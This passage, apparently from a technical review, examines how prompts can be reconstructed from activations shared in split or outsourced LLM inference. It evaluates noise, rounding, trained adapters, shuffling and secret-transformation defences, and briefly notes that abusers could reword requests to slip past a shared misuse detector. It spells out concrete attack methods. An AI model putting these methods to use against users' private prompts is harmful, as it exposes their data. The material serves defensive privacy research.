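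A real attacker has to rule out a whole vocabulary. If all 31,999 wrong tokens were at a distance of 4 from the right one, the noise would probably make at least one of them a closer match to the noisy activation than the right token. But that chance falls very quickly with distance. At a distance of 10, it is below 1 percent for all the wrong tokens combined (32,000 × Q(5)). The protection therefore depends on how many tokens have activations very close to the right token's.

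An attacker can also average out the noise if the device sends the same text repeatedly with fresh noise each time. Averaging n copies reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√n. With D = 4 and σ = 4, an attacker with one copy chooses wrongly 31 percent of the time. Averaging 16 copies reduces the standard deviation to 1 and the error rate to 2.3 percent. With 100 copies, the error rate is about one in 3.5 million.

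Repeated text is common, because many applications put the same instructions before every request. A chat program may also resend the whole conversation with each new message. A device could reuse the same noise for the same text. Averaging would then not remove the noise, but the recipient could see that the text had not changed.

### What noise did in tests

Qu and colleagues had each participant add Gaussian noise to the activations of Llama-65B before passing them on. With σ = 0.1, their attack recovered 87.7 percent of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 88.4 percent without noise. With σ = 1, it still recovered 79.5 percent, even though that much noise made the model's text much worse, raising its perplexity (as measured by a smaller model) from 4.8 to 14.2.

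In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026), Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh added noise after each of the first four layers of Llama-2-7B. The table shows their results for airline reviews. Higher perplexity means the protected model predicts the reviews less accurately.

| Noise (σ) | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 79.3% | 75.2 |
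| 0.5 | 31.5% | 2,958 |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 6,961 |

Noise at σ = 0.2 already badly damages the model but lowers the attack's recovery rate by less than five percentage points. The figures depend on the set-up. In another comparison in the same paper, noise of 0.1 lowered recovery from 88.4 to 76.4 percent. These noise levels can't be compared directly with those of Qu and colleagues, who used a different model and added noise at fewer points.

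Noise can also be added to the embeddings, before the first layer. Thomas and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B, then used their token-by-token search to reconstruct the prompts. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text is recovered in the right order, with 1 for a perfect copy. Noise of 0.01 lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.93 and had no measurable effect on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Noise of 0.1 lowered the score only to 0.91, but the model's LiveBench result fell to 5.8 percent of normal. These scores are for the most vulnerable of the six layers they tested, so a split at another layer might have leaked less.

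Thomas and colleagues also put a random embedding in front of the prompt, which changes all the later activations through attention. The score was again 0.93, with no loss of ability. Noise of 0.01 worked much better when the defender also shuffled the activations, lowering the score to 0.07. They warn that an improved attack might still succeed against this combination.

Dong and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of Llama-3-8B and attacked the middle layer with their learned inverter. They measured the model's ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which it normally scores 65 percent and random guessing scores 25. Noise with σ = 0.01 lowered the score to below 40 percent but barely affected the inverter. Noise with σ = 0.05 defeated the inverter but also reduced the score to chance. Noise with σ = 0.01 had not harmed Gemma, so a value of σ means little unless we know how large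 the original embedding values are.

### What a formal privacy guarantee would require

Differential privacy can hide one person's contribution to an average over many people. When a user sends activations to a server, they aren't averaged with anyone else's, so the guarantee has to cover each message by itself. This means that no message may be more than e^ε times as likely under one prompt as under any other.

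To achieve this, the device first has to limit the size of the activations, for example by shrinking any that are longer than some length C. Any two activations are then at most 2C apart, and the device adds enough noise to hide a difference of that size.

The amount is enormous. With ε = 1, an attacker choosing between two equally likely prompts may be right at most 73 percent of the time. According to the formula for Q, Gaussian noise can achieve this only if σ is at least 0.8 times the distance between the activations, or 1.6C. Each single number then receives noise that is typically larger than the length of the whole activation. With 4,096 numbers, the noise vector is about 100 times as long as the activation it protects. That is for one token, and a longer prompt needs still more noise. (Gaussian noise also meets only a slightly relaxed version of the definition.)

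The definition limits the answers too, whatever kind of noise the device uses. Suppose users might ask any of 1,000 questions, each with a different right answer. With ε = 1, the server's chance of giving a particular answer to one question must be at least 37 percent of its chance of giving that answer to any other question. The probabilities of all the answers to a question can't add up to more than 1, so the server can be right at most 0.27 percent of the time on average. To be right 90 percent of the time, it would need an ε of at least 9.1, and real users can ask far more than 1,000 questions.

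One possible way around this is for the device to store the noise it adds and try to use it to correct the result the server returns. Another is for the company to promise less, such as hiding only which of two prompts the user sent when they differ in a single token. That would leave the subject of the prompt visible and still require noise at every later position, because changing one token changes all the activations after it.

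Dong and colleagues added Laplace noise to the middle layer of Llama-3-8B after capping the size of each activation value at 200 or 500. With the cap at 200, the model kept most of its ability at ε = 5,000, but the inverter worked as well as it did without noise. That ε allows the same noisy activations to be up to e^5000 times as likely under one prompt as under another, so it gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. As they reduced the noise from higher levels, the inverter regained its accuracy at noise levels that still impaired the model.

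Their noise calculation also appears to treat each number separately. An activation has 4,096 numbers, so the guarantee for a whole activation would be even weaker, with ε up to about 20 million.

The choice of attack made a large difference in this test. Dong and colleagues' own optimisation attack, Token Basis Selection, recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest noise level.

### Rounding and deleting numbers

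Rounding activations saves bandwidth, so a defence based on it would cost little to run. Qu and colleagues tested it with the same attack on Llama-65B:

| Bits per number | Tokens recovered | Key terms recovered in full | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rounding | 88.4% | 66.1% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 78.9% | 50.9% | 10.2 |
| 4 | 28.9% | 0.6% | 28.3 |

Rounding to 8 bits hid about as much as noise of σ = 1 and did less damage to the output. Rounding to 4 bits protected nearly all names and other key terms, but it raised perplexity almost sixfold. These figures may overstate how well rounding protects prompts. Von Strauss found no identical activations after 8-bit rounding in smaller models, so a more thorough search might recover many of the tokens that this attack missed.

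Rounding the model's weights does even less to hide the prompt. Dong and colleagues' inverter reached a token F1 of 88.6 on a model with 4-bit weights, compared with 88.8 on the original model. Thomas and colleagues' search still scored 0.88 on a 4-bit version of Gemma.

Dropout sets a random share of an activation's numbers to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. When Dong and colleagues deleted at least 70 percent of the numbers, the inverter's output still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the original prompt. In their other experiments, however, similarity scores just above 70 went with a token F1 of only about 30 to 45, so heavy dropout seems to have hidden much of the wording. It also made the model useless, as Llama-3's exam score fell close to what guessing would achieve.

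A more careful method keeps the largest numbers, which matter most to the model's output, and deletes the rest. Researchers have suggested that such sparse activations improve privacy because they contain less data. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, tested this on image-recognition networks. They kept the largest 5 percent of the numbers and separated their values from their positions in the list, which the server normally receives together. They then trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from each part alone.

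The table shows how closely the reconstructions resembled the original photos, on a scale where 1 means identical. It also shows how often a face-recognition program, given a reconstructed face, picked the right person out of 211. Random guessing would succeed 0.47 percent of the time.

| What the attacker receives | Similarity of photos | Faces identified |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.559 | 38.4% |
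| Largest 5%, values and positions | 0.435 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.428 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 0.145 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 0.142 | 0.6% |

Nearly all of the remaining leak came from the positions, so encrypting the values but sending the positions openly would have protected almost nothing. Even when the decoder had seen no photos of the people it was tested on, it identified 20.8 percent of them from the positions alone. The positions take up at most 0.29 bits for each number in the activation, compared with 16 bits for a full value.

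The attack needs example images. An attacker who only optimised an image to match the positions got a similarity of 0.059, while a decoder trained on just 100 images reached 0.173. Randomising the positions removed the leak but cut the network's accuracy on the photos from 52 to 16 percent. Using the same positions for every image avoids that leak, but the values at those positions then reveal the image.

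Hoefler and colleagues did not test language models, but the positions of the largest numbers could be just as revealing in them. In a list of 4,096 numbers, the positions of the largest 5 percent can carry up to about 1,170 bits, and identifying one of Llama-3's tokens takes only 17. When Fan and colleagues set half the numbers to zero, their attack on text still recovered nearly all tokens after two layers.

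Another way to compress activations is to keep only the directions in which they vary most. Noorbakhsh and colleagues reduced Llama-2-7B's activations from 4,096 numbers to 256 this way, and a token classifier still recovered 87.2 percent of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 88.4 percent before compression. In Politis and Pappas's compression tests on GPT-2, most tokens also remained recoverable after layer 2.

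### Training a model to remove the prompt

Noise and simple compression damage activations regardless of what the numbers represent. Noorbakhsh and colleagues instead train small networks, called privacy adapters, to remove the information that identifies tokens and keep what the model needs. An adapter follows each of the first four layers on the user's device. It compresses each activation to 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers, then expands the result back to the original length.

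During training, another network serves as the attacker and learns to predict the prompt's tokens from the protected activations. The adapters' training minimises

(1 − λ) · L_model − λ · L_attacker

where L_model is the language model's error in predicting the next token and L_attacker is the attacker's error in predicting the prompt. A larger λ puts more weight on privacy. The training alternates between three steps that improve the attacker and one that improves the adapters.

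The adapters replace each activation instead of adding a correction to it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that adding a small correction, calculated from the activation without randomness, removes no information, because an attacker can in principle undo it. When they tried adapters that add such a correction, the accuracy of the attacker used in training fell to about 50 percent. A new attacker trained on the finished system recovered more than 85 percent of the tokens, so testing against only the training attacker would have missed the problem.

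The method comes with a guarantee that applies to every attack. Let I be the mutual information between the prompt and the protected activations, which is the number of bits that the activations reveal about the prompt. For a prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, the chance of an exact recovery is at most

(I + 1) / (n · log₂ V)

if all sequences of tokens are equally likely. The tests used prompts of up to 32 tokens and, for Llama-2, a vocabulary of 32,000, so the denominator is 479 bits. If the activations revealed only 47 bits, no attack could recover more than 10 percent of the prompts exactly.

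But nobody knows the value of I for a real system. The paper's only firm limit on it comes from the narrowest point of the adapter, where 256 numbers have to carry everything about a token. Even if each number could carry only one bit, together they could carry 256 bits, and identifying a token takes 15. The formula then gives a maximum success rate of about 1,700 percent, which rules nothing out. Real prompts are also far more predictable than random sequences of tokens, so an attacker needs fewer bits to identify them.

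The case for the adapters therefore rests on experiments. Noorbakhsh and colleagues compare the adapters with other defences and report that an attacker recovered only about 51 percent of tokens from Llama-2-7B. They describe this attacker as a newly trained copy of Luo and colleagues' classifier, but the figures match their results for the attacker used in training. The table below compares their separate results for the newly trained classifier, with 256 numbers and λ = 0.5, to those for Laplace noise of scale 0.1. Each entry gives the share of tokens recovered, then the perplexity.

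| Text | No defence | Laplace noise | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 88.4% / 32.9 | 64.9% / 75.2 | 63.4% / 90.1 |
| Medical questions | 85.1% / 17.3 | 61.1% / 31.5 | 53.7% / 60.1 |
| Court cases | 94.7% / 10.0 | 85.8% / 17.4 | 53.8% / 11.9 |

For court cases, the adapters are clearly better than noise on both measures. For airline reviews, they give almost the same protection as noise but worse predictions. For medical questions, they hide more than noise does but nearly double the perplexity. They add only 5.6 to 8.4 percent to the response time.

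Noorbakhsh and colleagues summarise the benefit as a reduction in attack success of up to 35 percent. Elsewhere, the paper gives that figure as the gap in recovery rates between two kinds of token within the same attack. At λ = 0.9, the attacker recovered 88 to 99 percent of punctuation and common words, but only 54 to 58 percent of the rest, which the paper counts as sensitive. These figures conflict with the main results for the same setting, where overall recovery was at most 45 percent, because an overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both kinds of token.

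The count of protected tokens also overstates the protection. In one example, the attacker recovered a question about patients with "Gangrene" almost unchanged, but the paper counts the disease as protected because it came back in lower case. Other examples are more convincing, such as a court case from which the attacker failed to recover a birth year and the city of Milan.

The researchers did consider an attacker who knew about the defence. They say one of their three attackers had the adapters' weights and trained on protected activations. However, it was a classifier that looked at each position separately, and the results table labels it as the attacker from training, so it may not have been a fresh test.

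None of the three attacks used a full token-by-token search. The adapters add no randomness, so an attacker with the adapters' weights could run one by passing each guess through the adapters as well. This search would fail only if the adapters made different tokens produce practically identical activations, and 256 numbers are more than enough to distinguish 32,000 tokens.

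## Do shuffling and secret transformations hide the prompt?

Unlike noise, a secret transformation need not damage the model's answer. The user's side scrambles the activations so that another machine can still compute on them, then unscrambles the result. The simplest version, a permutation scheme, gives the other machine the activations in a secretly shuffled order. Ordinary shuffling hides almost nothing from someone who can run the model. Newer schemes hide more, but each leaves some pattern unchanged that an attacker might use.

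Researchers proposed these schemes because full cryptography is slow. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one cryptographic system took 881 seconds to run a small BERT model once over a slow network, 865 of them spent sending data. Additions and multiplications are fairly fast under such protection. Much of the time goes to nonlinear steps, such as turning attention scores into weights.

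### Computing on shuffled numbers

A model can work on shuffled data as long as someone shuffles its weights to match. Suppose an activation is (1, 2, 4) and the weights are (3, 5, 7). The model multiplies them pair by pair and adds the results, which gives 3 + 10 + 28 = 41. If the activation becomes (4, 1, 2) and the weights become (7, 3, 5), the sum is 28 + 3 + 10, which is still 41. Most nonlinear steps also work in any order. Layer normalisation, for example, needs only the average and spread of the numbers.

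In *PermLLM*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a system for a user and a model owner who don't trust each other. It shuffles numbers only at the nonlinear steps. For everything else, the two parties split each number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and each computes on one part. At a nonlinear step, the user receives the real numbers in an order the owner has chosen, applies the function and splits the results again. With a fast connection, the system produced a token from a six-billion-parameter model about every three seconds, while earlier cryptographic systems had needed minutes.

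STIP, a 2023 scheme by Yuan, Zhang and Li, involves a model developer, a server and a user. The developer shuffles the model's weights, sends them to the server and tells the user the secret order. The user shuffles the numbers in each embedding the same way before sending it to the server. The server then runs the model as usual, with the numbers shuffled within each token's activation and the tokens still in their original order.

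STIP exposes the real attention scores to the server. It applies the same shuffle to queries and keys, so the shuffle cancels out when the server multiplies them. Luo, Chen and colleagues showed that the 2020 optimisation attack could rebuild the text almost perfectly from these scores. Using scores from the first block, it reached a ROUGE-L of 1.00 on BERT-Large and 0.97 on GPT-2 Large.

Centaur, their own scheme, closes this gap by splitting the attention scores between the developer and a cloud platform. The platform sees the actual numbers only at the nonlinear steps, after they have been shuffled. Centaur ran 5 to 30 times faster than the cryptographic systems they compared it with, and the models were as accurate as they were without protection. Three existing attacks on the shuffled numbers had average scores between 0.004 and 0.064, about the same as on random numbers. But these attacks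 were designed for numbers in their usual order, so their failure is little evidence that Centaur would stop an attacker who accounts for the shuffle.

The main argument for all three schemes is the number of possible orders. An activation of 4,096 numbers has more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ of them. Even 1,000 numbers have about 10²⁵⁶⁷, as Pal, Choi and colleagues point out in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*. No computer could try them all, but an attacker can recover the prompt without doing so.

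### How guessing gets around the shuffle

Thomas and colleagues adapted their token-by-token search to shuffled activations. In the toy model from that search, the prompt "b, c, a" gave the activations 2, 5 and 3.5. Suppose the attacker receives them with the tokens shuffled, as 3.5, 2 and 5. As a first token, a, b and c would give 1, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in the list, so the prompt begins with b, and the attacker crosses out the 2. After b, the three tokens would give 2, 3 and 5. Only 5 is still in the list, so the second token is c. The remaining 3.5 matches a.

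Prompts can be recovered from shuffled activations because, with causal attention, each activation still carries information about its token's position. Whatever order the rows are in, exactly one activation depends on the first token alone, exactly one on the first two, and so on.

If someone has shuffled the numbers within each activation, the attacker can sort them and compare them with the sorted numbers for each guess. Suppose the stolen activation is (9, 4, 2), and the guesses "cat" and "dog" give (2, 9, 4) and (5, 1, 8). The stolen activation and the one for "cat" both become (2, 4, 9) when sorted, so "cat" is the match. If someone has also shuffled the order of the activations, the attacker compares each guess with all the activations that are still unmatched, again after sorting the numbers in each.

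Thomas and colleagues tested each version on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same kind of short web texts as in their unshuffled tests. When they shuffled only the tokens, the search recovered essentially every prompt exactly from both models. When they shuffled only the numbers, it recovered more than 99 percent of prompts from the earlier layers and slightly fewer from the later ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly when they shuffled both.

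| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 16 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

Each activation had its own random order in this test, so drawing a new shuffle for every token doesn't help.

One kind of shuffle, which can move any number to any place in any activation, remains unbroken. The attacker no longer knows which numbers belong together and has to compare each guess with one large pool. PermLLM uses this stronger shuffle for functions that act on each number separately. But softmax and layer normalisation depend on which numbers form a row, so PermLLM uses the weaker double shuffle for those.

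Shuffling also seemed to work much better when combined with a little noise, as the previous section described. Combining it with a random embedding in front of the prompt had a similar effect, lowering the ROUGE-L score to between 0.17 and 0.19. These combinations probably would not withstand a better attack. The scores were no higher when only the tokens were out of order, even though each activation was then intact and the attacker had to compare it with at most 50 positions instead of one. The search may have accepted a wrong match early and never recovered.

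### What the break means for each scheme

The attack exposes prompts in STIP and Centaur. The server in STIP and the cloud platform in Centaur both see activations whose numbers have been shuffled. If the model has open weights, either one can run guesses at the prompt through a public copy, sort the numbers in the resulting activations and in the ones it sees, and compare the two lists.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) describes an even simpler weakness in STIP when the model is open. The server holds the shuffled weights and can download the originals, so it can work out the secret order by comparing the two.

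Keeping the weights private does not necessarily protect the prompt under either scheme. The server can run guesses through the shuffled weights it already holds, and lacks only the embedding table. Many models also use this table to score the next token, in which case the server already has a shuffled copy. Otherwise, Thomas and colleagues suggest, the server could collect embeddings from the requests it handles. It would then still have to work out which token each embedding stands for, perhaps from how often it appears.

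The consequences for PermLLM are less clear than Thomas and colleagues suggest. They correctly say that any party receiving the doubly shuffled activations can recover the prompt, but in PermLLM that party is the user, who wrote the prompt. Zheng and colleagues foresaw that someone might match guesses against the set of values, and gave this as a reason to send the shuffled activations to the user rather than the model's owner. The attack would expose prompts only in a version of PermLLM that sent these activations to someone else.

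### Why a proof of security missed the attack

STIP and Centaur also rely on a mathematical result about distance correlation, a statistic that measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. Let x be an embedding, W_A a random square matrix, π a random shuffle and W_B a random column of weights. The result states that, on average,

Discorr(x, xW_Aπ) ≤ Discorr(x, xW_B)

The right-hand side describes what remains after reducing the whole embedding to one weighted sum. The schemes' designers concluded that a shuffled activation reveals no more than that sum, and that nobody could rebuild an embedding from it.

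Thomas and colleagues accept the inequality but not the conclusion, because an attacker with a list of candidates doesn't have to rebuild anything. One precise number may be enough to tell the candidates apart. They prove that two different activations usually remain some distance apart when each is reduced to a weighted sum. For activations of 4,096 numbers and standard normal weights, there is at least a 32 percent chance that the two sums differ by at least 1/64 of the original distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the activations' numbers. They have not tried the attack on such sums.

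Low correlation also does not mean that recovery is hard. A codebook that assigns each word a random number creates little correlation between a word's meaning and its number, but anyone with the codebook can read the message. Thomas and colleagues prove that one pair of quantities can have a lower distance correlation than another and still be easier to decode. The inequality also concerns an average over random matrices, so it is not guaranteed to hold for the weights of a particular model.

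The result treats each embedding separately and covers only a linear step. It leaves out attention, the step that lets an attacker confirm one token before guessing the next.

### GELO: mixing tokens with a fresh secret

Belikov and Fedotov designed GELO for clouds that have a few graphics processors with a trusted execution environment and many without one. The trusted processors keep the activations and send only some large multiplications in the attention layers to the others. They run the first few layers and the last one entirely on their own.

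If each row of H is one token's activation, the trusted processor draws a secret matrix A and sends out U = AH. The ordinary processor multiplies U by the public weights W. The trusted processor then undoes the mixing:

A⁻¹(AHW) = HW

If two tokens have the activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), A could replace them with their sum and difference, (1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 1). The ordinary processor never receives either original. Every batch of tokens gets a new A, so an attacker can't combine evidence from many batches to work out one fixed secret.

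The fastest choice for A is an orthogonal matrix, which acts like a rotation. But then UᵀU = HᵀH, so the attacker learns exactly how the activations' numbers vary together within the batch. To obscure this, GELO can add random "shield" rows before mixing. Belikov and Fedotov recommend that shields make up about 5 percent of the rows, each 4 to 10 times as large as a normal activation.

They first tried algorithms for separating mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording. With shields no larger than the activations, the best 5 percent of recovered activations in larger batches had a similarity of about 0.97 or more to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Shields ten times as large reduced this to below 0.28. Knowing some of the tokens in a batch did not help much in recovering the others.

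Next, they trained a network with 60 million parameters to identify which texts were in a batch. Random guessing would put about 6 percent of the probability on the right texts. With shields ten times as large as the activations, the network put 50 percent on them for Llama 2. Varying the number and size of the shields reduced this to 7 percent, but with the same setting it was 54 percent for a Qwen model.

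Recovering individual activations was harder. The network did no better than chance when the number and length of texts varied from batch to batch. When every batch contained four texts of 64 tokens, it put up to 41 percent of the probability on the right activations, even though the shields were five times the size of the activations. The failures may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of training the network.

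These tests leave out a simpler attack. In the example above, the last number in each original is twice the first number plus the middle one, and the same is true of any mixture that A could produce. An attacker can use the mixtures to find this rule and check whether a guessed activation fits it. For example, (1, 0, 2) fits, but (1, 1, 1) doesn't. In general, mixing rows never changes the set of lists that can be built by adding and scaling them. A token-by-token search could use this check instead of a distance, and shields would not stop it because they only add a few more rows.

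This follows from algebra, not from an experiment. Rounding would make the check less reliable. The check would also be less reliable because Llama 2's activations vary mainly along about 123 directions, so wrong guesses would nearly fit. It fails completely if a batch has at least as many independent rows as an activation has numbers (4,096 in Llama-2-7B), because mixtures of those rows can form any list of that length.

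GELO slows batches that large by a greater percentage. In a simplified test on one machine, it added about 20 percent to the running time for 256 or 512 tokens, 33 percent for 4,096 and 50 percent for 8,192. These times included copying the data between two graphics processors. In a working prototype, speed fell from 3,679 to 669 tokens per second, mostly because of moving data between processors. The protected model's most likely next token matched the original's at least 98.8 percent of the time in 16-bit arithmetic.

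### AloePri: a secret code for the whole vocabulary

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, a scheme that scrambles the text itself. It replaces each token with another according to a secret list, so that "fever" might always become "violin". The customer adapts an open model to this code and uploads it to the cloud. The server receives a coded prompt and returns a coded answer, which the customer decodes.

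To prepare the model, the customer reorders the embedding table and the output table according to the code. A server could undo this by comparing the reordered tables with the public ones, so the customer also adds noise to the reordered tables and multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret matrices. Each matrix cancels with another later in the computation. The customer does this once, and the server can then use ordinary software.

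On the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, AloePri reduced accuracy by 0 to 3.5 percent and ran about as fast as the unprotected model. Lin and colleagues tested attacks that try to undo the transformation, train an inverter or count tokens, and report that these recovered less than 5 percent of the tokens. In the same study, several earlier defences reduced accuracy by more than 30 percent, and attackers still recovered over half of the tokens. Lin and colleagues say AloePri is meant to protect against attackers with limited means, not against the worst case.

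A fixed code preserves the order, repetitions and frequencies of the tokens, as in a newspaper cryptogram. The server can gather more text with every request.

It also holds a model that behaves almost like the public one. An attacker could run single tokens through both models and compare the sorted probabilities for the next token. If "violin" in the coded model gives nearly the same sorted list as "fever" in the public model, it probably stands for "fever". The noise in the tables has to make such matches hard to find while keeping the answers accurate. How well the noise does this matters more than the number of possible codes.

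### ConjFormer: rotating the activations

Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, replace the shuffle with a secret rotation. Rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), and another angle would change the values altogether, so sorting no longer works. In their system, ConjFormer, the customer multiplies every embedding by a secret orthogonal matrix U and uploads weights transformed to match. If O is the secret rotation for a layer's output, the weights W become

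Ŵ = OWUᵀ

The server does the whole computation in rotated form, and the customer rotates the result back.

Ordinary transformers can't do this exactly, because their normalisation step scales each number separately. ConjFormer instead scales all the numbers in an activation by the same amount, so rotating the input rotates the output, a property called orthogonal equivariance. In models trained from scratch, this change raised perplexity by only 0.1 to 2 percent. After further training on medical abstracts, the difference was between −1 and +0.4 percent.

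A rotation, however, preserves a vector's length. For example, (3, 4) can be rotated to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. Each token's embedding has a characteristic length, so a server with the public embedding table can identify nearly every token by length alone. ConjFormer therefore depends on the customer fine-tuning the embeddings and keeping the new table secret. Yukhimchuk and colleagues used large training steps to move the weights far enough from the public ones.

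They then tried to find the rotation by aligning the uploaded weights with the public ones. After fine-tuning, the attacker's top ten guesses included the right token at most 1.3 percent of the time. Always guessing the ten most common tokens would probably do better, so the alignment had found almost nothing. But their comparison attack on unprotected models was also weak. Its top ten guesses included the right token only a little over 35 percent of the time, far below what stronger attacks achieve on fine-tuned models.

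Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that the server also still sees the distances between activations, any repeated tokens and the real attention scores. Luo, Chen and colleagues rebuilt whole texts from attention scores, but their attacker knew the model's exact weights. ConjFormer's attacker has only the public version, which may be what protects the prompt. A customer who fine-tuned only lightly would have less protection.

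### How to judge a secret transformation

A large number of possible secrets is weak evidence that a transformation is safe, because an attacker may not need to find the secret. Safety depends more on what the transformation leaves unchanged and whether an attacker can calculate the same thing for a guessed prompt. Shuffling an activation leaves its sorted values unchanged, and a match on those values almost always confirms the guess. Standard encryption reveals the length of a message, but that rarely confirms a guess about its words.

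| Scheme | What stays unchanged | How long the secret lasts |
|---|---|---|
| STIP, Centaur | The values in each activation | As long as the server uses the same shuffled weights |
| GELO | The lists that the activations can form together | One batch |
| AloePri | The order and frequency of tokens | As long as the server uses the same coded model |
| ConjFormer | Lengths, distances and attention scores | As long as the server uses the same rotated weights |

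A reused secret lets the attacker combine evidence from many prompts. GELO can change its matrix with little work because the model's weights stay the same. Changing the code in AloePri requires preparing and uploading the model again. For DeepSeek's 671 billion parameters, that upload is at least 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A fresh secret helps only if a single use isn't enough to reveal the prompt, and with shuffling a single use is enough.

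An attacker who can choose some of the input has a further advantage, as the repeated-token attack on KV-Cloak showed. In STIP and Centaur, the developer tells users the secret order. If many users share one set of shuffled weights, a server operator could open an account and receive the order too. Centaur rules this out by assuming that the cloud platform and the client do not work together.

AloePri and ConjFormer give each customer or deployment its own secret, so a server operator can't use an account with one secret to decode requests made under another. But customers feed their models text that other people wrote. The operator could email a company whose assistant summarises incoming mail, then look for that message among the scrambled requests. In AloePri, each word of a matched email would reveal one entry in the company's secret code.

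## Which sharing designs reduce the exposure?

Scrambled activations still carry information about the prompt, so they are safe only until someone finds a way to check guessed prompts against them. A company can avoid this risk by sharing only labels or noisy totals, which reveal the least and add almost no overhead. If the other party has to run the model, that won't work, and protected hardware is the most practical choice for large models because cryptography is still far too slow.

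### Sharing results in place of activations

Suppose two companies, A and B, run the same open model and want to catch customers who use it for fraud. They could pool their activations and train a detector on the pool. Or A could train a detector and send it to B, which would run it on the machines where B's activations already are. Both companies need the same model because the numbers in an activation mean different things in different models.

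A simple detector is a list of weights and a threshold. If the weights are (2, −1, 1) and the threshold is 3, a prompt with the activation (1, 0, 2) scores 2 − 0 + 2 = 4, so B flags it. B then deletes the activation and keeps only the score or the label "flagged".

A single score reveals little about the activation, since (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4) also score 4. But each additional detector gives another equation. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 exact scores from independent detectors would be enough to calculate the whole activation.

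Someone who can test guesses may need only one score per token to recover a prompt. If B reported an exact 32-bit score for every token position, A could run each possible token through the model and the detector and look for a matching score. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, which should usually be enough to tell 128,000 tokens apart. One exact score for a whole conversation would not allow this search, but A could still use it to confirm a guess about the full text. B would be safer reporting a rounded score or, better still, a label. A yes-or-no label carries at most one of the roughly 17 bits needed to identify a token.

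A label can still be sensitive. For example, A could send a detector that responds to mentions of pregnancy instead of fraud, then learn from B's labels which customers had written about pregnancy. B can guard against this by testing the detector on its own texts and never sending labels for individual customers.

B could instead report a total, such as 40 flagged customers out of 10,000 in a month. One customer can change this count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of 1 gives differential privacy with ε = 1. The reported count would typically be off by one or two. B has to count customers rather than prompts, because one person could send hundreds of flagged prompts. The guarantee weakens with each report, to ε = 12 after a year of monthly reports.

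Secure aggregation, which hides each contribution to a sum, doesn't protect two companies from each other, because each can subtract its own contribution from the total. If company A contributed 12 to a total of 19, it knows that company B contributed 7, so the noise has to provide all the protection.

The detector's weights can leak information too, since comparing two versions may expose the activation of a prompt that A added in between. A could add noise to its averages before calculating the weights, but this works badly for rare kinds of misuse, which are the main reason to pool data. Suppose A averages n harmful prompts and caps the length of each activation at C. For ε = 1, each of the 4,096 numbers needs Gaussian noise of at least about 1.6C/n, so the whole noise vector is about 100C/n long. That is ten times the maximum activation length with ten prompts, but only a hundredth of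 it with 10,000.

To detect rare misuse, A would do better to train the detector on invented prompts, because its weights would then contain no customer data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues found that detectors trained this way also worked on real conversations. But abusers who get hold of the weights can reword a request until the detector no longer flags it.

These risks follow from arithmetic, not from an experiment on companies that share detectors.

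### Splitting the prompt among several parties

Labels don't help someone who needs other people's computers to answer a prompt. In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) propose a system that gives each computer the activations for only some of the token positions. They presented it together with their token-by-token attack at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

The split is possible because most steps in a model process each position separately, and only attention combines them. Cascade gives the attention step to additional computers, each of which receives the queries from one group of positions and the keys and values from another. This doesn't change the model's answer, because the partial results can be combined into the same weighted average. Suppose attention gives three tokens the weights 1, 3 and 4, and their values are 10, 20 and 30. The weighted average is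 (10 + 60 + 120)/8 = 23.75. A computer that has only the first two tokens returns their average, 17.5, and their total weight, 4. A computer that has only the third returns its value, 30, and its weight, 4. Combining the two results gives (4 × 17.5 + 4 × 30)/8, which is also 23.75.

With ten tokens, three parties and clusters of two tokens, the layout is:

- Party P holds positions 1, 2, 7 and 8.
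- Party Q holds positions 3, 4, 9 and 10.
- Party R holds positions 5 and 6.

P can read its own four tokens immediately, because it receives their embeddings and can look them up in the public table. To recover tokens 3 to 6, it has to guess all four together and check the result against the activation at position 7. Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10²¹ combinations. P can't recover tokens 9 and 10 this way, because none of its activations depends on them.

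Thomas and colleagues would count five unknown tokens here because they include token 7, which P has already read. This matters in small layouts. They assume that an attacker can search through two unknown tokens but not three, and conclude that two parties with clusters of two tokens are enough. But in that layout, only two tokens are missing between clusters. Their attack needed about 100 guesses per token on average, so a party might find both missing tokens in about 10,000 tries.

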